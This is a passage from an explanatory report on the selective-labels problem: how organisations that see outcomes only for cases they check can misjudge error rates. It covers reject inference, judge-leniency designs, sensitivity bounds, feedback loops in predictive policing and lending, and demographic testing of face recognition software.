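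Lenders developed their own methods, called reject inference, to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) describe several in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. The simplest shortcut, the "known good-bad" approach, treats approved borrowers as if they were the whole population. Coston and colleagues warn that this can be highly misleading, particularly for comparisons between groups. Proper reject inference uses data on approved borrowers to fill in outcomes for refused applicants, for example by reweighting or extrapolation.

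Judging a model only on the cases selected for checking can make it look worse or better than it is. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated organisations that do this, as when a tax authority audits only the returns its model picks out. Cook measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a faulty case scores higher than a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model with a true AUC of 0.830 appeared to score only 0.719 on the half of cases it had rated highest, because the easy contrasts between obviously sound and obviously suspicious cases had disappeared. But when a different, equally predictive model had chosen the cases using unrelated information, the first model appeared to score 0.936.

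In 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem* drew attention to information that decision-makers have but that is missing from the data. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a loan officer may form an impression in an interview. If this information also predicts the outcome, people with identical records who received different decisions can differ in risk, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding.

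### Assuming that the records explain the selection

The most common approach is to assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, checked and unchecked ones are equally likely to be faulty. Statisticians then call the labels "missing at random", although the selection of cases to check may be far from random overall. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as this type of missing-data problem when recorded characteristics fully account for the selection.

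Suppose caseworkers, rather than a threshold, chose which claims to investigate. Of 1,000 claims of a certain kind, they investigated 250 and found 50 faulty. Reweighting counts each investigated claim as four, giving an estimate of 200 faulty claims. But if the caseworkers chose well, using hesitant telephone answers that were not recorded in the file, the true total might be only slightly above 50. Liu, Molinari and Velez call such knowledge "soft information" and give interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples.

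The assumption is hard to test because testing it requires the missing outcomes. It is especially doubtful when the decision that hides the outcome is based on a prediction of that outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they do not expect to recover, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that such decisions may also depend on bedside observations nobody recorded. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and specialists' judgements for the others.

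Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely true under selective labels, even without hidden information. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If courts release none of them, the data contain no outcomes for these defendants to reweight.

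An automated threshold meets the first requirement but not the second. If the office flags exactly those claims whose score exceeds *t*, and the score depends only on recorded characteristics, no hidden information affects the selection. But the other claims have no chance of being checked, so their weight would be one divided by zero. When caseworkers choose which claims to check, they may check one claim and not a similar one, which provides overlap, but they may also be acting on information that isn't in the records.

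### Filling in the missing answers

An analyst can instead train a model on the checked cases and use it to predict the answers for the others. Unlike reweighting, this gives predictions even for kinds of cases that never appear among the checked ones, but those predictions are extrapolations. A model trained only on flagged claims learns how the riskiest 12% of group B differ from one another, and its training data contain no examples from the other 88%.

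Cook's correction assumes that scores and the underlying tendency to be faulty follow a joint bell curve. It estimates the curve from selected cases and calculates the AUC that the full curve implies. In the simulations where the model had selected the cases itself, this recovered the true AUC of 0.830. The assumption even lets the method estimate the base rate without checking any cases below the threshold. But Cook had generated the data from the same bell curve that the correction assumes. If real fraud included a type that scored low, the flagged claims would contain no examples of it.

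Economists use related methods, named after James Heckman, that model selection and outcome together. According to Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, such models depend heavily on the assumed mathematical form unless the analyst adds other information. Balachandar and colleagues add a known base rate. They studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer, and published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for the whole group. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 1% among untested women.

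With a trustworthy base rate, the benefits office could also calculate how many faulty claims it missed. If it knew that 5% of group B's 10,000 claims, or 500, were faulty, it could subtract the 250 it caught and conclude that it missed 250. Cancer registries exist independently of any one screening programme, but a benefits office rarely has a comparable outside count of faulty claims and would usually need random checks to produce one.

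De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes with experts' decisions in the kinds of cases that experts almost always decide the same way, because those decisions are probably right. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which referrals to investigate. If a model gave a referral less than a 5% chance of investigation, they assumed that no placement in foster care would have followed. This made little difference on the real data, because few referrals fell below that level. It helped considerably on partly invented data, but the researchers had created that data on the assumption that consistent decisions were correct.

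Experts can also agree because they share a bias. At the benefits office, the method would mark every cleared claim as sound because the system always clears similar claims. The estimated false negative rate would be zero by assumption, and a model retrained on those labels would learn to repeat the system's misses.

Methods for filling in missing answers can rest on opposite assumptions. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares nine such methods for cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges may have decided differently from the larger Grand Chamber that hears selected appeals. One method assumes that the judges who voted for a violation were right, and another assumes that those who voted against it were. The existing records cannot show which assumption is correct for cases that never reached the Grand Chamber.

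Lenders sometimes use a substitute outcome, such as whether a refused mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. This works only if the substitute matches the true outcome as often for refused applicants as for approved ones, but a bank can measure that match only among the people it approved.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts offer another way to observe missing outcomes because some judges are more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases by rota, each judge should receive a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes can then be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this difference between judges in a method called contraction.

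Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, the most lenient judge releases 90. A stricter judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear in court. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 releases and remove the ten that the model rates as riskiest. If only eight of the remaining 80 failed to appear, the model seems to do better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. This comparison uses only the outcomes of released defendants, so researchers don't have to guess how detained defendants would have behaved.

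This works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random, the judges differ enough in leniency, and the most lenient one has decided many cases. It cannot evaluate a model that would release more than 90 in 100. It also leaves out the ten defendants the lenient judge detained. The result could change if the model would have released some of them, because we don't know how they would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic.

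Drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), D'Amour gives a more rigorous account of what a comparison can establish. When a model only makes recommendations on past cases, the uncertainty comes from the cases that people refused and the model would have accepted. The fewer there are, the narrower the range of possible results. A randomised trial of two live systems can establish more. Suppose the benefits office randomly assigned equal numbers of claims to two screening methods, and one found 40 more faulty claims than the other. Apart from chance differences, both methods received the same number of faulty claims, so the one that found more must also have missed 40 fewer. The office would know which method missed fewer faulty claims, but not whether that method missed 50 or 5,000.

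Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate error rates by race in bail decisions. They plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge releases against that judge's release rate, then extend the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. If misconduct is 12% among people released by a judge who frees 60% of defendants, 15% at 75% and 18% at 90%, a straight line reaches 20% at full release. This 20% is the estimated base rate, which they can use to calculate the missing error rates. The estimate is more credible when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then extends only slightly beyond the data.

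The line can mislead if judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which each of three judges sees 600 negligent and 400 diligent people. The most accurate judge clears 41% of them, and 7% of those cleared are negligent. The least accurate clears 49%, and 55% of those cleared are negligent. A straight line through the three judges' results puts the negligent share of cleared people above 100% before the clearance rate reaches 60%, although only 60% of all the people are negligent.

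An automated office may lack this variation between caseworkers. If one model applies the same threshold to all claims, there are no investigations by more thorough caseworkers to show what it misses. Replacing many caseworkers with a single system can make decisions more consistent, but it also removes a source of evidence about the system's errors.

### Allowing for a limited hidden difference

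Between assuming nothing and assuming that the records explain everything, an analyst can set a limit on how much the checked and unchecked cases differ. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, work out the consequences. For cases with characteristics *x*, let δ(*x*) be the share of faulty cases among the unchecked minus the share among the checked. The true risk is then

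risk among checked cases + share unchecked × δ(*x*)

Setting δ to zero gives the missing-at-random answer, and letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. For any limit in between, the researchers calculate a range for error rates and other measures.

They applied this to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. The bank's test model had an AUC of 0.637 if refused and accepted applications with the same characteristics were equally likely to default. If the applications that led to no loan could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, which is not much better than guessing, to 0.705.

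The method can also show how fragile a group difference is. The model's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those above. This difference could disappear only if the analysis allowed the hidden default rate to reach at least 1.69 times the observed rate for similar applicants. A bank cannot tell from its records whether a ratio that high is plausible, but people who know why applicants were refused or went elsewhere may have a view.

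The method requires overlap, so the benefits office cannot apply it to individual kinds of claims. It can use a cruder version for group B as a whole:

| Assumption about cleared claims in group B | Most faulty claims missed | Highest possible false negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8,800 | 97% |
| Faulty no more often than flagged claims | 1,833 | 88% |
| Faulty at most half as often | 917 | 79% |
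| Faulty at most a fifth as often | 367 | 59% |

Even under the last assumption, under which the system has real skill, the possible range is zero to 59%. The office would need evidence from outside its own file to justify choosing a fifth rather than a half or a tenth.

### Looking for a better system without the missing answers

Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether another system would do better, not its own error rates. In American employment law, for instance, a practice that disproportionately harms one group may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez study what selectively observed outcomes reveal about the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of results that no system can improve for one group, or make fairer between groups, without making something else worse.

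When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal flag rates, they can test whether an alternative improves on the current system without restricting how outcomes come to light. The records already show flag rates, so only accuracy is uncertain. The test fills in each missing outcome with whatever the current system decided, which makes that system look as accurate as possible. An alternative that still does better will do so whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct an alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap in flag rates.

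In the invented office, for example, flagging nobody in group B would add 250 errors and avoid 950. This is true however many of the 8,800 cleared claims are faulty, because both systems clear those claims. But an office that considers a missed fraud much worse than a needless investigation would still reject the change.

The test cannot show the current system's error rates. It does not yet cover fairness defined as equal false positive or false negative rates, which depend on the missing outcomes. It also excludes any kind of case for which nobody ever observed an outcome, so an office with a strict threshold could not use it as it stands. Identifying the whole frontier, for any measure of accuracy and fairness, requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

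### Why a random draw is different

Counter-sampling makes those two assumptions true by design. When a random number decides which cleared claims an investigator examines, the choice cannot depend on the claimant's honesty, the caseworker's hunches or anything else about the claim, recorded or not. Liu, Molinari and Velez give such random selection as a sufficient condition for labels to be missing at random. Overlap also holds if every cleared claim has a nonzero chance of being examined.

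Suppose the office checks a random 5% of its cleared claims in group B, or 440 claims. If it missed 250 faulty claims in all, it should expect to find about 12 or 13 in the sample. If it missed 2,000, it should expect about 100. The office can now distinguish the two columns that produced identical records, without a theory of how fraud relates to the score, an outside base rate or a lenient colleague for comparison.

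A random check works only if investigators complete every case in the sample and reach the right answer. If they drop the difficult claims or cannot trace some claimants, the completed cases are no longer a random sample. With only a dozen or so faulty claims in the sample, chance still affects the results, so the office has to consider each group when choosing the sample size.

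## Simulations: how a system's own records reinforce its errors

An organisation that never checks its cleared cases still uses its records to judge the system, retrain it and plan the next round of work. Researchers use simulations to study the effects of this over many rounds. They set the true answer for every case, or take it from complete data, and then hide the answers a real organisation would not see. They can then compare the incomplete records with the true answers.

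Three mechanisms can make the records misleading:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The organisation judges a system only on cases whose true answer it learned | A hospital assesses a model only on the tests that doctors still ordered |
| Retraining on selected cases | The organisation also uses those cases to update the system or decide where to look next | Police patrol where earlier patrols recorded crime |
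| Decisions that change the outcome | Acting on a case alters the person or place, and so the true answer | An applicant who is refused credit cannot build a credit history |

Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, concludes that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias, so finding a loop is not enough to know its effect on the bias.

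### A good model that appears to fail

Missing evidence can do damage even if nobody retrains the system. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a common blood test would give an abnormal result. Such a model could spare patients unnecessary blood draws. When it predicts the result with near certainty, the doctor sees an alert recommending against the test.

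If the doctor agrees, the hospital never learns the result. It therefore loses the results the model could predict most easily and keeps the doubtful ones. Corbin and colleagues simulated this on 10,000 past orders for each test. The AUC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% below the true figure. A hospital that relied on this number could conclude that a successful model had deteriorated and switch it off.

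In Cook's simulations, missing results could make a model look either worse or better than it was. A model with a true AUROC of 0.84 appeared to score 0.68 when borderline cases were more likely to have a known result, and 0.91 when clear-cut cases were. When the chance of seeing a result depended on the result itself, the AUROC stayed correct, but a true precision of 75% appeared to be 61% or 86%. A hospital therefore needs to know why results are missing before it can tell which measures to trust.

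The researchers propose withholding a small random share of the alerts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 orders would trigger an alert and the hospital withholds 5% of these alerts, or 30. Each of those 30 results then has a sampling weight of 20, so together they represent all 600 orders. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUROC at every alert threshold, although the estimates became less precise as the withheld share shrank. The hospital has to leave out results from tests that doctors ordered despite seeing an alert, because their reasons may not be in the patient's record.

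### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known simulations of retraining concern predictive policing, in which police use software to choose where to patrol based on past crime records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor. The algorithm gives each small area of a city a background crime rate and predicts a temporary rise above it after each recorded crime, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Police then give extra attention to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

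Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime happened in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mainly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In this run, the software reproduced a bias already in the data, without any feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would discover 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The predictions became more and more concentrated on the places already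 targeted.

The study did not use predictions from a live deployment. The Markup (2021) attributes the scarcity of independent reviews to companies not publishing their raw data. The survey-based estimates also place drug crimes where users live, which may not be where the crimes happen. HRDAG, the human-rights research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the feedback loop does not depend on these estimates, because the extra crimes discovered in targeted places would distort even records that started out representative.

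### Why patrols run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One police officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day has four steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
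3. If the officer finds a crime there, add a ball of the same colour.
4. Use the new contents of the urn for the next day's draw.

A district's share of the balls is therefore both the system's estimate of that district's share of crime and the probability that the next patrol goes there. The aim is for each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime.

Suppose a patrol has a 40% chance of finding a crime in A and an 80% chance in B. District B should then receive two thirds of the patrols. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we follow the average course of events, ignoring luck, the records develop like this:

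| Day | Records from A | Records from B | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 150 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| 400 | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| 750 | 70 | 490 | 88% |
| 1,200 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

The share passes the correct level after about two months and keeps rising. By day 150, the officer visits B on three days out of four. An average day then adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 records from A and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from B. B gets six times as many new records as A, although it has only twice as much crime, because the difference in crime affects both the number of patrols and how often each patrol discovers a crime.

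Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and each district starts with ten records, B's share would take billions of years to reach 90% in the averaged calculation used for the table. Luck could produce a lopsided split much sooner. Discarding old records, as PredPol does, could also speed this up because each new record then carries more weight.

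If crime is equally common in both districts, A's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. Suppose police begin with 30 records from A and 10 from B because they used to patrol A more. On average, A will continue to receive 75% of the patrols. The officer keeps finding crime in A, while crimes in B go unrecorded when the officer isn't there, so the records continue to support the original belief that A has more crime.

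The researchers also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use implied that the busier district should get 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there. The same happened when the researchers replaced the second district with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents, where the busier district's correct share was 61.0%.

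Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the police patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, solving the model's equation for the Oakland rates gives the busiest district about 60% of the patrols when the correct share is 56.7%, or 66% when it is 61.0%. These errors are much smaller than those without resident reports, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at the true rate in every district.

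### Correcting the update

The proposed correction changes only what enters the records. When the officer finds a crime, the system draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is from the other district. At day 150 in the example, the system would record a crime found in B 25% of the time and one found in A 75% of the time. The average additions to the records become 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for B and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for A, which is the correct ratio of two to one.

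Discarding records wastes information. A police force could instead keep every discovery and weight it by one divided by the chance that the officer would visit that district. Either method works only if each district has some chance of a visit.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs, each lasting a year. Each district's share of patrols still fluctuated considerably with the correction, but it did so around the correct value, whereas without the correction it varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. The researchers caution that the correction may fail if police find crime more easily in some places than in others. They also tested it on only two districts at a time.

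### Lenders that never see their mistakes

A lending system that refuses everyone with certain characteristics in every round never learns whether any of them would have repaid, so it can keep refusing them. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring.

Bad records are enough to start a cycle in which a system reinforces its own errors. In one example, 70 of 100 people in a group repay their loans, but errors record 40% of those repayments as defaults, so only 42 people appear to have repaid. A model that approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50% will then refuse the whole group. Because the group gets no new loans, there are no new repayments to correct the records.

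For their main experiments, the researchers deleted every successful borrower in one group from a model's initial data. The group made up 15% of applicants. Over 12 rounds, the lender received 100 new applications a round, along with repeat applications from people it had refused. It retrained the model each time on everyone it had approved. The researchers compared several policies with a lender whose initial data were representative. In the simplest setup, the results were:

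| What the lender does | Approval rate in the excluded group | AUC in the lender's data | True AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only retrains | 0.0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Approves 1% of refused applicants at random | 14.6% | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| Approves 1%, favouring those with the lowest scores | 21.3% | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Tells refused applicants what to change | 41.6% | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| Combines advice with random approvals | 53.0% | 0.767 | 0.738 |
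| Starts with representative data | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |

The lender that only retrains has the best AUC when measured on its own data, but the worst true AUC. Retraining more often would not help, because the model never receives an example that contradicts it.

Advice worked faster than random approvals, but the simulation assumed that every refused applicant followed it and applied again. Advice also helps less if the changes improve the applicant's score without improving their ability to repay. If applicants cannot change enough to win approval, the group stays excluded.

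Random approvals will eventually reach every group, but this can take a long time. If the excluded group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender approves 1% of refusals at random, it will approve on average one member of the group for every 10,000 refusals. Some people approved at random will default and damage their credit records, which the researchers see as an ethical objection to random lending.

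### Limiting the cost of exploration

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, designed a method that limits these losses in every round. The model decides on the kinds of applicants the lender already has enough experience with. From the other kinds, the lender approves a small number at random, with better odds for those who look promising.

The number of unfamiliar applicants the lender can approve depends on a cap on the share of approved borrowers who default. Keswani and colleagues call this share the false discovery rate, because they treat approval rather than refusal as the positive decision. Suppose the cap is 15% and the model keeps the rate to 10% among familiar applicants. If the lender approves 1,000 of them, it can also approve 58 unfamiliar ones. Even if all 58 default, at most 158 of the 1,058 borrowers will default, which is just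 under 15%.

The researchers tested this on records of about 251,000 Californians, treating an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repaying a loan. They split the data into 40 rounds and started the lender with a biased set of approvals. A good loan earned 200 and a bad one cost 500:

| Method | Average revenue per round | Default rate among approved applicants | Gap between black and white applicants in the share of good borrowers approved |
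|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploration with fairness rules | 74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
| Retraining with fairness rules, no exploration | 71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| Ideal model that sees every outcome | 75,700 | 14% | 12 points |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 12% | 9 points |
| Yang and colleagues | −14,700 | 35% | 12 points |
| Rateike and colleagues | −17,200 | 12% | 2 points |

The last three rows are earlier methods for the same problem. The new method earned far more revenue than these, but its lead over retraining without exploration is small compared with the variation between runs. On a second data set, of German credit applicants, it earned 8,800 a round compared with 8,700 without exploration, and the gap between men and women was 6 points with or without exploration. In these tests, exploration cost the lender little, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

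### When a refusal changes the applicant

The lending simulations so far assume that each applicant's chance of repaying stays the same unless the applicant acts on advice. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), the lender's decisions can change that chance. Applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. An approved applicant gains a point by repaying and loses one by defaulting. A refused applicant's score doesn't change.

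The researchers wanted people who could repay to have the same chance of a loan in both groups. A lender cannot check this using only the applicants it approved, because they all received loans, so the measured gap is always zero. The researchers' method therefore predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. It also penalises the lender for making its approved and refused applicants too different from each other, because this makes the predictions less reliable.

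In the lending simulation, the true gap was 3 percentage points with this method and between 30 and 41 points with four standard methods. Three of the standard methods included fairness rules but could measure fairness only among approved applicants. A version of one of these with access to every true outcome had a gap of 5 points. The fairer method reduced the lender's income, however. The lender's resources started at 1,000 and averaged about 1,250 with the new method and 1,630 with the standard ones.

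The advantage was smaller in two other simulations. For bail decisions, the gap in correct decisions was 5 points, compared with 6 to 13 for the standard methods. For school admissions, the gap in exam success was 12 points, compared with 14 to 18, and no method reached the target of 5.

The theory behind the method requires every applicant to have some chance of approval, but a version that refused everyone below a cutoff still kept the lending gap to 5 points.

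Random approvals cannot fully solve this problem. They can show how many refused applicants would repay if approved today, but not what their scores would be if the lender had approved them two years ago.

### From simulated loops to real police forces

These studies show that a feedback loop can arise under stated assumptions, but not how often one does in practice, because the researchers chose the conditions that produce it. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% increase in discovered crime, and Chien and colleagues deleted the successful borrowers. How strongly a real organisation's records respond to its decisions has to be measured.

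Changing the assumptions can also change who is harmed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used recorded crimes in Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many past crimes. The study simulated 300 days under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

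Both approaches developed feedback loops, so giving up predictive software would not necessarily remove the problem. Patrols guided by PredPol's algorithm detected the highest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest average gap between black and white neighbourhoods in five. But the algorithm's bias grew faster, and it might do worse over a longer period. When the simulations used records of all types of crime, patrols tended to shift towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

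Records based on victims' reports can also be inaccurate. Semsar and colleagues review a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes had fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their true crime rate. They also discuss an experiment in which hot spots appeared within 48 days even though the researchers had spread crime evenly at random. The hot spots disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback. But police could visit only the ten top-ranked areas, so some concentration was inevitable even if the areas were nearly identical.

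Evidence from live policing is more mixed. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. As Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial did not examine whether patrols became concentrated after long use, so it cannot rule out a feedback loop that develops slowly.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the effects of PredPol patrols using a change in a large American city. Until November 2019, the city's daytime predictions covered assaults, robberies, vehicle crime and reports of shots fired. The police then added burglaries, which changed some of the areas on the patrol maps. The software kept calculating the old areas without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols.

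The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 targeted areas. That leaves fewer of these crimes to record, which lowers the next prediction and works against a runaway loop. Jabri also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, probably because officers noticed more of them. Adding traffic incidents to the software's data could strengthen the loop. This city's predictions did not use drug offences, the only crimes in Lum and Isaac's simulation.

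The patrols reduced crime, but they also widened the gap between black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The gap in traffic arrests widened too, apparently because police arrested more black people. Jabri measured the effects of individual patrol assignments, so the study shows whether each type of crime strengthens or weakens the feedback loop, but not how large the loop's effect would be over several years.

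## Tests on samples where every answer is known

Evaluators can run a real system on cases whose answers they already know. This gives them the same advantage as researchers running a simulation, who know every true answer because they set it. By checking the cleared cases as well as the flagged ones, evaluators can find every error in the sample and calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group. Precision and the false omission rate are less informative because both depend on the base rate, which the evaluators set when they choose how many faulty and sound cases to include.

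Face recognition suits this design well because evaluators can photograph the same person several times, so they know which pictures should match. The software scores how similar two faces are, and a score above a threshold counts as a match. It can make a false match (a false positive), which pairs two different people, or a missed match (a false negative), which fails to pair two pictures of the same person.

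### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an influential early study, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Existing picture collections were poorly suited to comparing groups because people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

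"Gender Shades" sorted the portraits by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. It counted the three lightest types as lighter skin and the other three as darker. None of the gender classification programs it tested had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's program had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, although it was wrong about only 12.1% of all the faces.

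These programs do not identify anyone, so the figures do not measure how often face recognition picks out the wrong person, which requires a test of matching.

### Matching faces across fifty groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

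NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, describes the current tests. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, so that algorithms with different scoring scales can be compared. It then identifies the best and worst rates among 50 groups, which combine two sexes, five age groups and five regions. To measure missed matches, it compares medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits of the same people.

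Missed matches tend to come from poor photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall person. False matches vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

False match rates can still differ greatly between groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, describes research covered by the Federation of American Scientists. The research compared men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50 with women from West Africa who were older than 65. As of March 2025, even the best-performing system had a false match rate 358 times as high for the women.

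A ratio doesn't show how common the error is. Suppose the lower rate were 1 in 10 million comparisons. The higher rate would then be about 36 in a million, which still sounds negligible. But a police search compares one face with a whole database. If each comparison has an independent chance *q* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match among *N* stored pictures is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

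With 30,000 stored pictures of similar people, this gives 0.3% for the first group and 66% for the second. NIST cautions that some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so evaluators need to test searches directly.

### The search tool used by British police

British police use face recognition to identify unknown people in pictures such as stills from security cameras. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of candidates. A trained operator compares the candidates with the original picture by eye and passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

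The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test this software. The test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used pictures of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Evaluators searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the person. In 3,914 others, the evaluators left that picture out, so any candidate the software returned was a false match.

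Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it then also returns candidates when the person is not in the database at all. A threshold removes the weaker candidates, and the results depend heavily on where it is set. In this table, a missed match means that the right person was not among the top two candidates above the threshold:

| Threshold | Missed, Asian | Missed, Black | Missed, white | False, Asian | False, Black | False, white |
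|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test but increased the overall share of missed matches from 0.2% to 8.1%. At 0.80, the software found nearly everyone in all three groups, but false matches were far more common in searches for Black and Asian people than for white people. At 0.90, there were no false matches in any group, but the software missed Black people most often and Asian people least often. An evaluator who reported only missed matches at 0.80, or only false matches at 0.90, would have found little or no gap between groups.

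The size of the gap also depends on whether the evaluator reports it as a difference or a ratio. As the match threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference in false match rates between Black and white people shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, while the ratio between the two rates grew from about 4 to more than 100.

Grouping results by ethnicity alone hid a large difference between Black women and Black men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points because the sample contained only 60 Black women, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between them and Black men.

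### Who ends up on the list

A false match can harm someone whose custody photograph is in the database by making them a suspect, but it does not harm the person in the search picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search picture, so who is at risk also depends on whom police search for.

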